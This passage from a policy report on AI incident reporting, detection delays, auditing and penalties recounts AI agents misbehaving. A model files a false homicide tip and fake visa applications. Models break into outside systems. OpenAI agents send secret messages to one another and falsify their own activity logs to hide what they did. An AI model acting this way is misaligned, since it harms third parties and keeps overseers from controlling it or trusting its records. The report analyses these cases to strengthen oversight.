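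A report written after 15 days is likely to be more accurate than one written on the second day, but other companies with the same fault could go two weeks without a warning. California's November recommendations would cut the limit to 48 hours. That would work best if the state also accepted an incomplete first notice, since a company often can't explain an agent's behaviour within two days.

### How slow detection escapes a deadline

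Two cases that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 show that these deadlines can achieve little by themselves. On the night of 18 July, the company's Claude Haiku 4.5 model was making up and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it came across a Philadelphia police tip form about an unsolved murder. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone matching the description near the scene, and submitted the form.

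The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's explanation that it had banned logins, new accounts, purchases, the entry of personal data and destructive submissions, but that its instructions still allowed the model to submit forms. A spam filter caught the tip, so no investigator saw it.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Anthropic took 72 days to detect the tip and another nine to report it, 81 days in total.

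None of the laws in the table would have required a report of this event, and the reports they do require go to government agencies, not to the people affected. If a law had required Anthropic to notify the police within 72 hours of discovery, the police would have heard by 1 October, 75 days after the tip instead of 81. If Anthropic had searched its logs for such events every week, the police would have heard within 16 days of the tip, even if Anthropic had still taken nine days to notify them.

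In the other case, a model submitted the 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* reports that the model submitted one in May and 19 in August, and that the department processed none of them. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* reports that Anthropic detected the incidents in late September. At least two months passed between the May application and the other 19, which the company might have prevented by searching its logs in that time.

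A reporting deadline that starts at discovery, however short, can give a developer a reason not to look for incidents, because no deadline applies to an incident that nobody has noticed.

Developers can search large numbers of old records, but the Anthropic review that found three break-ins missed a separate batch of transcripts. A wider scan then found a fourth case from January, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* puts the later search at 481 million transcripts. The missed batch shows that a developer needs a complete list of its agent sessions before it can claim to have searched them all.

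A regulator could require developers to search for incidents on a fixed schedule, starting with sessions in which an agent contacted an outside system. It could also require every report to give three dates: when the incident happened, when the developer detected it and when it was reported. Of these, California's form is required to ask for only the first. A stricter rule would count the reporting deadline from the date the developer should have discovered the incident. That would penalise a developer for failing to look, but the state would have to prove what a competent search would have found.

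### Reports from other people

Developers are not the only possible source of reports. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They compared the systems on seven points:

- the goal of the system;
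- who sends and receives reports;
- whether it covers safety, rights or security;
- whether it covers only harm or also near misses and hazards;
- whether reporting is compulsory;
- whether those who report stay anonymous;
- what happens after a report.

They found that information about an incident is often spread among several parties. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) learns of an estimated 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7% of all reports and add details to another 7% that somebody else also reported.

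Outsiders have already found AI incidents that developers had missed or not disclosed. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, AI companies disclosed some of this year's agent breakouts only after independent researchers had discovered them. California's reporting system is open to the public as well as developers. Anthropic's draft federal bill would require outside evaluators to report an "imminent enumerated risk" to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts.

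But the Philadelphia case also shows the limits of relying on outsiders. The police had the false tip in their system for more than two months without knowing anything was wrong. To an officer reading it, the tip would have looked like an ordinary message from a member of the public. The model left the name and contact fields blank, according to Reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία*.

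### Keeping evidence and tracing an agent

To explain why an agent acted as it did, an investigator needs more than a record of the damage. Useful evidence includes the agent's instructions, its reasoning, every tool action with its time, the exact model version, the test environment's settings and any alerts from the monitors. The exact version matters because developers keep training their models, and a later version may not repeat the behaviour. Even the same version can act differently on a second attempt, so a rerun can't reliably replace the original log.

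The developer also has to keep the logs for longer than it takes to detect an incident. If Anthropic had deleted its test transcripts after 30 days, the record of the false tip would have disappeared six weeks before anyone looked for it. The EU code requires companies to keep their incident documentation for at least five years, but a company can't document an incident from logs it deleted before noticing the incident. California's five-year rule covers the full text of published documents, not the logs of agent sessions. The federal guidance on control incidents is voluntary, so it doesn't require companies to keep those logs either.

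At OpenAI, the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. A developer should therefore keep a copy that its agents cannot reach, preferably one that the computing system records independently. Comparing the two versions would also reveal an attempt to conceal activity.

Tracing an agent to its developer is a separate problem. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous system had attacked it, but OpenAI didn't admit responsibility until five days after Hugging Face's announcement. If agents carried a signed identifier when they contacted other systems, a victim could look up the developer and ask it to stop the agent. An impostor might copy a badly designed identifier, and an agent that has escaped its controls might drop its own. The developer's network would need to attach the identifier so that the agent couldn't remove it. Even then, an agent could avoid it by finding another route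 to the internet.

### Who may read the reports

California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so a journalist or a competing developer cannot request one. The Office of Emergency Services may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing the risk to trade secrets, public safety and security. The EU AI Act's confidentiality rules also cover information that developers give the AI Office.

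The public will see only California's anonymised yearly summary, due from 2027, and the office must leave out anything that would endanger trade secrets or security. The first summary might omit the Hugging Face breach, because the office concluded that the breach was not reportable.

Aggregation also works badly when there are few companies and few incidents. Suppose a summary lists three incidents of models deceiving their developers. Engineers at other companies would learn that such deception occurs but not which controls failed. If the summary added that the models had altered their activity logs, engineers would learn something useful, but readers could probably guess the company.

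Some secrecy is justified, because a description of an open weakness helps attackers and companies are likely to write more candidly if competitors and plaintiffs won't see every word. But these reasons don't apply equally to every part of a report. The method of attack is dangerous to publish until the companies exposed to it have repaired the fault, and occasionally after that. It is rarely dangerous to publish that an incident occurred, what kind of control failed and how long detection took.

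Security researchers who find a software flaw commonly give the manufacturer 90 days to repair it before they publish the details. A similar compromise could work for AI incidents. The regulator could warn other developers in confidence at once, publish the basic facts within weeks, and publish the technical account after a fixed period unless the company shows that publication would still help attackers. People whose systems an agent entered should hear immediately, because they may need to change passwords or check their records.

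### Safe harbour

A company that describes its own failure in detail creates evidence that others can use against it. The Pulse of NH reports that after the Hugging Face breach, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued OpenAI, which told ABC News that the case was "completely without merit". A safe harbour is meant to keep companies candid by limiting how regulators or courts can use a report against the company that made it.

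The usual model is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send accounts of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. It also waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days and meets other conditions.

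Those ten days start when the person knew, or should have known, about the violation. A safe harbour for AI developers could copy this condition, so a company that never searched its logs would lose protection.

Other parts of the system are harder to copy. Removing a name protects one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but readers could often identify a frontier developer from the events alone because there are only a handful. A company's lawyers could also use a report to obtain immunity for conduct the company would have had to disclose anyway. An AI safe harbour would therefore have to rely less on anonymity and more on rules about what officials may do with a report.

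Wei and Heim explain that one reporting system cannot easily support both learning and punishment, because people will not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. Industries therefore seldom combine the two goals, and aviation and nuclear power run several systems. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for employees in different jobs, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has separate systems for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors.

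For frontier AI, a body without enforcement powers could receive confidential reports of near misses, while a regulator received compulsory reports of harm. The case for protecting those who report is strongest for near misses, because there is no victim to compensate and officials might otherwise never hear of them. It is much weaker when an AI agent has damaged somebody's systems. The safe harbour could then stop a regulator from using the report to impose a fine, but still let the victim use other evidence to seek compensation. It should not protect false reports or deliberate concealment.

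A safe harbour removes one deterrent to reporting but does not reward it. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends protection from liability within a regulatory regime and suggests a kind of bond for voluntary reporting. In a hypothetical example, a developer would pay $10 million when it joined and get back $2 million for each year it took part in good faith. The sums would have to be large to matter to frontier AI companies, and somebody would have to judge good faith without knowing what a company had left out.

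### The White House task force's changing approach

The US government has tried both threats and incentives. In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force under Jay Clayton, told AI companies that they had a national security duty to report and repair incidents. Its leaders warned that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would "not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

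These demands have no legal force of their own. The task force named no penalty and no way to check compliance, and it did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the September accord with six AI companies as voluntary too. In mid-November, IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* noted that the administration had still announced no mandatory reporting.

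The administration can still use existing law. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* quotes Clayton on AI products that hack websites: "If your product does that, you are responsible." Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, said it would work with the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI* adds that legal experts expect difficulty because legislators did not write product liability and anti-hacking laws with AI models in mind. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflicts over who pays.

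On 12 November the task force discussed incentives, but accounts differ on whom it wants to protect. Bloomberg, citing an unnamed official, reported that officials urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious ones, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. Reuters, as carried by CNA, cites an administration statement that officials discussed ways for critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Reuters describes the work on reporting standards for AI developers separately.

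The two accounts may describe parts of the same plan, but it is unclear from the published information whether AI developers would get protection. The Reuters account is better sourced. The difference matters because a bank that reports an attack is usually a victim, while a developer that reports its own agent may be responsible for the harm.

Even on Bloomberg's account, the recommendation would not be a full safe harbour, because federal agencies can decline to bring their own cases but cannot by themselves stop a private lawsuit or a state attorney general. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies some protection for qualifying security monitoring and for voluntarily sharing information about threats. The Act was due to lapse in early December 2026 unless Congress extended it. It is also unclear how far the Act would protect a developer's account of its own agent's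 misconduct.

On 3 December the administration and the accord's signatories agreed on dates for audits and internal controls. The milestones listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* do not cover incident reporting. Clayton has said the task force is considering compulsory reporting, and its recommendations are due in February 2027.

### Who investigates

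The company knows its own systems best and can start investigating within hours, but it has the most to lose from an unflattering conclusion. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigate the Hugging Face breach, though no law required it to. Outside access proved valuable, because the inquiry revealed the agents' secret messages and falsified logs after California officials had already decided that the breach was not reportable.

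The inquiry covered only 18 days of events, including the July attack, so it could not have covered late May, when the agents first gained unauthorised internet access and an internal team noticed some of it. Its terms also barred the investigators from judging OpenAI's safeguards. They could establish what the agents did during the attack, but the public depends on OpenAI to explain why its safeguards failed and why nobody acted on the earlier signs.

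Anthropic has given METR broader terms for investigating the company's own incidents. Anthropic says that METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. The first agreement lasts eight weeks. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs, but any extension requires the company's consent.

Voluntary inquiries leave the company under investigation in control of the terms. The US National Transportation Safety Board avoids this problem because it does not need an airline's permission to investigate an accident. Manufacturers and airlines supply technical help, but the board decides the probable cause. Federal law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, so the board can concentrate on causes while the courts assign blame.

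An equivalent for AI would need the power to obtain logs, interview staff, and examine safeguards and management decisions. It could investigate only the most serious incidents, since few people outside the developers have the necessary skills. Requiring it to investigate every near miss would occupy those people with events that a company could analyse itself.

### Repair and shared lessons

A company that identifies only part of the cause will probably fix only part of the problem. In the four break-ins that Anthropic found, a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet during tests that should have been offline. The Next Web's conclusion that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out" is true of how the models got online, but Anthropic also found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. The company also described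 the models' behaviour as reckless, meaning that they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Correcting the configuration would not change either tendency.

The false police tip poses a similar choice. Adding forms to the list of forbidden actions would prevent an exact repeat, but the model might then email an office or post a comment, which the list doesn't cover. Anthropic stopped the automated testing process, added a validation step for future tests and built tools that detect and block this kind of behaviour. These measures are broader than a new line in the instructions. To show that they work, the company could run the same process on practice websites and count how many unwanted submissions get through.

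Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has extended its offline monitoring to "most other forms" of internal use of frontier agents. It is also building controls to stop staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protection. To follow up, a regulator would need to know what share of use remains unmonitored and when Anthropic plans to close the gap.

Other developers may have the same weaknesses. One outside company built the evaluations in all four break-ins, according to The Next Web. If it also builds tests for other developers, those developers would need to know which configuration failed. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow a set of practices, but it cannot impose them on tests of its competitors' models.

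Companies already have one private channel for sharing such information. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) notes that details of how they use the agreement are unclear. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a warning reaches the engineers who need it, and non-member companies may hear nothing.

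### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's September 2026 brief argues that current reporting laws do not reliably lead to investigation or shared lessons. OpenAI did notify the EU of the Hugging Face breach, but the brief points out that the EU requires neither an independent external investigation nor regular sharing of lessons between developers. The brief makes seven recommendations.

| Recommendation | What it would change |
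|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Officials would hear of some faults before anyone suffered harm |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Developers would report incidents with unreleased models |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | A company could no longer refuse an inquiry |
| Require more reliable attribution of agents | Victims could trace an agent to its developer |
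| Specify what data developers must preserve | Investigators could count on finding the necessary logs |
| Try out safe harbours for candid, early reports | Companies would risk less by reporting |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share lessons | A report would lead to a repair, at other companies too |

Rules on preserving data are the best place to start. They cost little compared with running the models, and every later stage depends on them. Independent investigation would probably add the most knowledge, but it needs new legal powers and people with the right skills. It makes sense to trial safe harbours, since nobody has tested one on companies that compete as intensely as AI developers. The trial should have an end date, and officials should compare the number and detail of reports before and during it.

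None of the seven recommendations sets a standard for how quickly a developer must detect an incident. A developer could preserve every log, report as soon as it discovered a problem, cooperate with investigators and complete its repairs, and still take 72 days to notice a false tip to the police. Lawmakers who adopt the recommendations should also require each developer to search for incidents and publish how long it typically takes to detect them.

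## Verifying the disclosures and enforcing them

Detection times, monitoring coverage and incident counts come from the developer's own records, and no US state will require an outside audit of them until 2028. An outside check can range from finding a document on a website to judging whether a safeguard is good enough, so readers need to know which kind took place.

### What an outside check can establish

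The hypothetical developer monitored 46,000 of its 50,000 agent sessions in a quarter and reported 92% coverage. An outsider could ask four questions, each harder to answer than the last.

| Question | What the checker does | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the document exist? | Looks for the framework and the figure on the company's website | Internet access |
| Does the figure match the records? | Recalculates it from the monitoring logs and the computing-cluster records | Both sets of records and the definition of a session |
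| Did the control work when tested? | Stages unauthorised actions and counts how many the monitor flags | Permission to test the company's systems |
| Is the control adequate? | Judges whether this monitor, at 92% coverage, keeps the risk acceptable | Threat analyses, technical experts and a standard for acceptable risk |

A figure could match the records exactly even if the monitor misses many unauthorised actions. Even a monitor that caught every staged action could be inadequate if most of the unmonitored sessions had internet access.

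Controls on agents are hard to test. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that no standard process exists for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent evaluations, told the AP that testers used to check only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent could do that with somebody else's password, so testers have to examine every step.

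The last question has no agreed answer until someone decides how much risk is acceptable, so two competent auditors could study the same evidence and disagree. The state laws leave the acceptable level of risk to the developer.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Corporate auditors offer two levels of assurance. For limited assurance, the auditor mostly interviews staff, compares the figures with earlier periods and follows up anything odd. The auditor can then report only that they found nothing to suggest that the figure is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, the auditor also tests the company's controls and checks samples against the original records. The auditor can then state that the figure is correct in all material respects. Listed companies' annual accounts need reasonable assurance, while European ESG reports need only limited assurance.

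To give limited assurance on the 92%, an auditor would need the definition, summary data and time with the engineers. Reasonable assurance requires access to individual sessions. The auditor would randomly sample the sessions that the company counted as monitored and look for evidence that the monitor had read each one. If all 60 sampled sessions passed, the auditor could be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the counted sessions had been wrongly included. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 sessions. A second sample, from the cluster's records, would show whether the company had left sessions out of the total.

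At either level of assurance, the auditor checks a developer's statement against a criterion. An auditor can't give useful assurance that a developer monitored its agents "as appropriate", because the phrase doesn't specify a criterion. A regulator should therefore define its metrics before requiring assurance on them. It could begin with limited assurance while developers improve their record-keeping, and move to reasonable assurance once the definitions have been stable for a year or two.

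### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois's audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The auditor must judge whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess whether the senior staff responsible for carrying out the framework have enough authority to do it.

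An auditor following these rules should be able to tell whether a developer's figures match its records, and perhaps whether its controls worked. The act doesn't require the auditor to assess whether the framework is adequate. It requires "generally accepted auditing standards" but doesn't specify limited or reasonable assurance, and the profession has no settled standard for auditing AI safety. Auditors could therefore report substantial compliance after either a week of interviews or months of tests. The EU avoided this problem by specifying reasonable assurance in its rules for auditing large online platforms under the Digital Services Act.

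The audit provisions also don't require the auditor to check whether the developer reported every incident it should have. The auditor can examine how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, because the framework must cover that. But the audit covers only the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports and false statements, and the duty to report critical safety incidents is in a different section. Legislators could close this gap by adding a yearly review of a sample of alerts.

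The developer may require auditors to work on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The state's emergency agency and attorney general receive only the redacted version of the report, so if an auditor found that monitoring covered only 40% of internet-connected sessions, officials might never see the figure. Illinois could require developers to give officials the full report without exposing it to the public, because the act already exempts unredacted audit reports from freedom-of-information requests.

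### California's rules for auditors

California has regulated AI auditors but does not yet require audits. Governor Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. An applicant must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. Once designated, it must report every year on its standards and methods.

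Regulators could learn from these reports which metrics auditors find workable, but the reports don't have to include any developer's results. Developers don't have to hire one of these organisations. If somebody sues a company over harm from its AI, an audit that followed the agency's standards counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. That is a sensible compromise, because if a clean audit protected companies completely, they would have a strong reason to look for a lenient auditor.

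The second law, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public registry of auditors by January 2029. After that, unregistered auditors may not sell or conduct the audits the law covers. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry. Auditors may not seek a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version of the bill also barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but legislators dropped that rule, so an auditor who hopes to join the company after the audit has a reason to avoid offending it.

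Illinois's first audits are due a year before California's registry has to open, so Illinois developers can't rely on the registry to find a qualified auditor. Frontier developers in California may make little use of it at first, since SB 53 doesn't require audits. That would change if the legislature adopted the state's November recommendation to require independent testing.

### Evaluators inside the companies

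A yearly audit can miss a problem that lasts three months. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators could work inside a company throughout the year and might notice within days if a team started running agents without a monitor.

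But neither pledge has the force of law. The Associated Press points out that the companies can limit evaluators' access or drop their evaluations. An evaluator who publishes an embarrassing finding may therefore lose access. US nuclear power plants have stronger outside oversight. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every operating plant, and the operator can't send them away. It also limits how long inspectors stay at one plant so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect.

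Anthropic's draft federal bill would have outside evaluators register with the Department of Commerce, but the department's ability to supervise them is doubtful. Its AI testing centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The Associated Press found that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. Registering evaluators is easier than testing models, but somebody must still judge the evaluators' competence and remove the bad ones. The bill would also need to settle whether the developer or the department picks the evaluator for each review.

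### The White House accord

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (4 December 2026) quotes a Semafor report that the six signatories and the White House task force had agreed on deadlines for the accord's four central goals. A White House statement carried by CNA gives the dates.

| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
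| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place, and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The auditors are due to start in January, a month before the minimum standards exist. They could spend that month learning how each company works, but they can't yet check compliance. The companies will write the standards themselves. Crowell & Moring note that the signatories agreed to meet regularly to do this, which may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. A public body that set the standards could avoid much of the antitrust risk and would have less reason to make them lenient.

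The auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). A system can pass that assessment while the company's published statements about it are false. For example, a monitor designed to review 60% of sessions would pass if it reviewed 60%, even if the company had told the public that it reviews them all.

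The administration hasn't said how it will monitor the companies, but the deadlines make the accord easier to judge than most voluntary promises. From January, journalists and legislators can ask each company to name its auditor and publish the terms of engagement, and a company that refuses will at least have to explain why.

### Who pays, who sets the scope and who may publish

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Are the findings public? |
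|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | Developer | The act | Yes, with redactions |
| California verification organisation | Usually the company it assesses | The organisation and its client | No duty to publish |
| Embedded evaluators | Depends on the agreement | The company and the evaluator | Depends on the agreement |
| White House accord | Company | The company, within the accord's broad terms | No duty to publish |

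Illinois forbids payments that depend on the audit's result, and California will consider the same safeguard when it designates verification organisations. Even with this rule, an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. A field experiment in Gujarat, India, published in 2013 by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues, tested a remedy. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just inside the legal limit. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

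A state could copy this by collecting a fee from each frontier developer and assigning the auditors itself, but few people are qualified to do the audits. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California must strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing AI, and the career moves they disclose illustrate the shortage. Since working on their report, one person has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives incident reports. Random assignment works badly if there are only three auditors and two recently worked for the company being audited. Even so, the state could hold the fees and recheck some of the auditors' work.

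Who sets an audit's scope can matter as much as who pays for it. The terms of METR and Redwood's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach kept them from judging OpenAI's safeguards. For a compulsory audit, the regulator should set the minimum scope and let the auditor widen it. The auditor should also be free to publish its overall conclusion and to say whether the company refused any of its requests. The company could ask to keep technical details secret, but the regulator should decide.

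### Fines and false statements

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53 by a large developer, depending on the violation's severity. In Illinois, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. According to National Law Review, a company there can be fined for missing reports, prohibited false statements, failure to obtain an audit, unreported incidents and failure to follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois act, so a customer or victim can't sue under it.

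These sums are small for the companies. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. At that rate, it takes in $1 million about every eight minutes and $3 million in about 24 minutes. Even for a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold for these duties, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On a turnover of $65 billion, 3% is $1.95 billion.

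The total penalty under the state laws depends on how a court counts violations. If a developer broke its monitoring commitment for 90 days and a court counted that as one violation, the maximum in California would be $1 million. If the court counted each day separately, the maximum would be $90 million in California and $268 million in Illinois ($1 million for the first day and $3 million for each of the other 89). Legislators could remove this uncertainty by setting a daily penalty for continuing breaches and linking it to revenue.

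Both states also prohibit large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they carry out their frameworks, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This ban becomes much more useful once a company publishes figures, because a claim that its monitoring is "robust" would be difficult to disprove. If a company claims to monitor every agent session when its staff know it monitors 60% of them, the attorney general can compare the claim with the logs.

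### Whistleblowers and official inquiries

An auditor who samples the records may never learn that a whole category of sessions is missing, but an employee who built the system might know. California and Illinois both forbid retaliation against certain employees who report serious dangers or legal violations, and both require large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists stronger internal reporting duties among the features Illinois added to the common model.

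The protection covers a narrow group. The Illinois General Assembly defined a covered employee as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team who notices that a monitor is off may not qualify. California's general employment law gives such an engineer some protection, because it covers employees who report suspected breaches of the law to the authorities, and a large developer that ignores its own framework breaks SB 53. If the AI laws covered all staff and contractors, people would not have to work out whether they are protected before they speak up.

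Whistleblowers and watchdogs still need an official who will act. After the Midas Project complained about GPT-5.3-Codex, California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation into OpenAI. Investigators could find out things that outsiders can't, such as when staff began using the model widely, what safeguards were running that day, and whether OpenAI had read its framework the same way before the release. Other developers would also learn from a published decision how much freedom they have to interpret their own commitments.

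The Federal Trade Commission has wider powers over misleading claims and can act against deceptive statements even where no AI law applies. A company that falsely claimed to have met the terms of the White House accord could therefore be breaking the law, although the accord is voluntary. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can obtain an order and seek large penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating an earlier privacy order. In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies.

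However, the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also one of the four leaders of the White House task force, which negotiates with the same companies over the accord. This gives him a conflict of interest that a state attorney general doesn't have, though he may keep the two jobs separate.

### Securities law as a further check

Anthropic filed for a public offering in October 2026. A company that sells shares to the public must describe its business and material risks in a registration statement. The Securities and Exchange Commission reviews these disclosures but does not judge whether the company's products are safe.

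The stronger check comes from the people who could lose money. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the registration statement misstated a material fact or left out a fact needed to make it accurate. They generally don't have to prove the company meant to deceive. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they made a reasonable investigation. Before the sale, their lawyers therefore have a reason to ask for monitoring logs and incident records, which few outside researchers get to see.

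Suppose a developer sells $20 billion of shares and states that it monitors all its internet-connected agents, when it monitors only 40% of them. An unmonitored agent then causes serious damage, the truth comes out and the shares fall 20%. Investors could claim up to $4 billion, though the company could argue that part of the fall had other causes. A single fine under SB 53 would be at most $1 million. Securities regulators can also punish misleading statements about safety. In 2022, Boeing paid $200 million to settle the SEC's charges that, after a fatal crash, it had misled investors about the safety of its 737 MAX.

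Companies often protect themselves with long lists of things that might go wrong. US courts have let investors challenge warnings that present a danger as hypothetical after it has happened. Anthropic has disclosed that its models broke into four outside organisations, so telling investors only that its models "could" gain unauthorised access to other systems would be risky.

Securities law still leaves much uncovered. It protects investors, not the owner of a hacked database, and it covers only information that matters to investors. A near miss might not affect the share price even if engineers learned a great deal from it. Companies that sell shares privately are also subject to fraud rules, but they don't have to publish a registration statement.

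### Whether liability makes companies promise less

Critics of these laws object that a company that can be fined for breaking its framework will put less in it. They have a point under the present state laws. A developer that promises to monitor every agent session and monitors 97% has broken its framework, while a competitor that promises "appropriate" monitoring and monitors 40% may not have. A cautious lawyer would advise the first company to make the vaguer promise. Anthropic already keeps a thinner framework for compliance with SB 53 than its voluntary policy, though fear of fines may not be the reason.

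The exception for good-faith statements covers what a company says about its conduct, not a failure to follow its framework. Because companies must publish and justify material changes, outsiders can see when a company weakens its commitments, but a company whose framework was vague from the start has no specific commitments to weaken.

Dropping liability altogether would again let companies make ambitious promises at little risk, and xAI's handling of its honesty limit shows how little such promises can be worth. It would be better to require some disclosures regardless of what a company promised. If both developers had to report the share of sessions they monitored, customers and regulators would see 97% and 40%, and the second company would gain nothing by promising less. An audit could confirm both figures.

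The law could also separate goals from commitments. A developer would label full monitoring as a goal and report its progress each quarter, as companies do with targets in ESG reports. It would face a serious fine for misreporting its progress, but none for missing the goal. Congress made a similar distinction in 1995, when it gave listed companies some protection for forecasts that come with meaningful warnings.

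Under this arrangement, a company could label everything a goal, so the law would have to set a minimum list of binding commitments. Companies might then promise no more than that minimum. But a minimum that covered the most important safeguards and that auditors could test would still be better than longer frameworks whose promises nobody can enforce.
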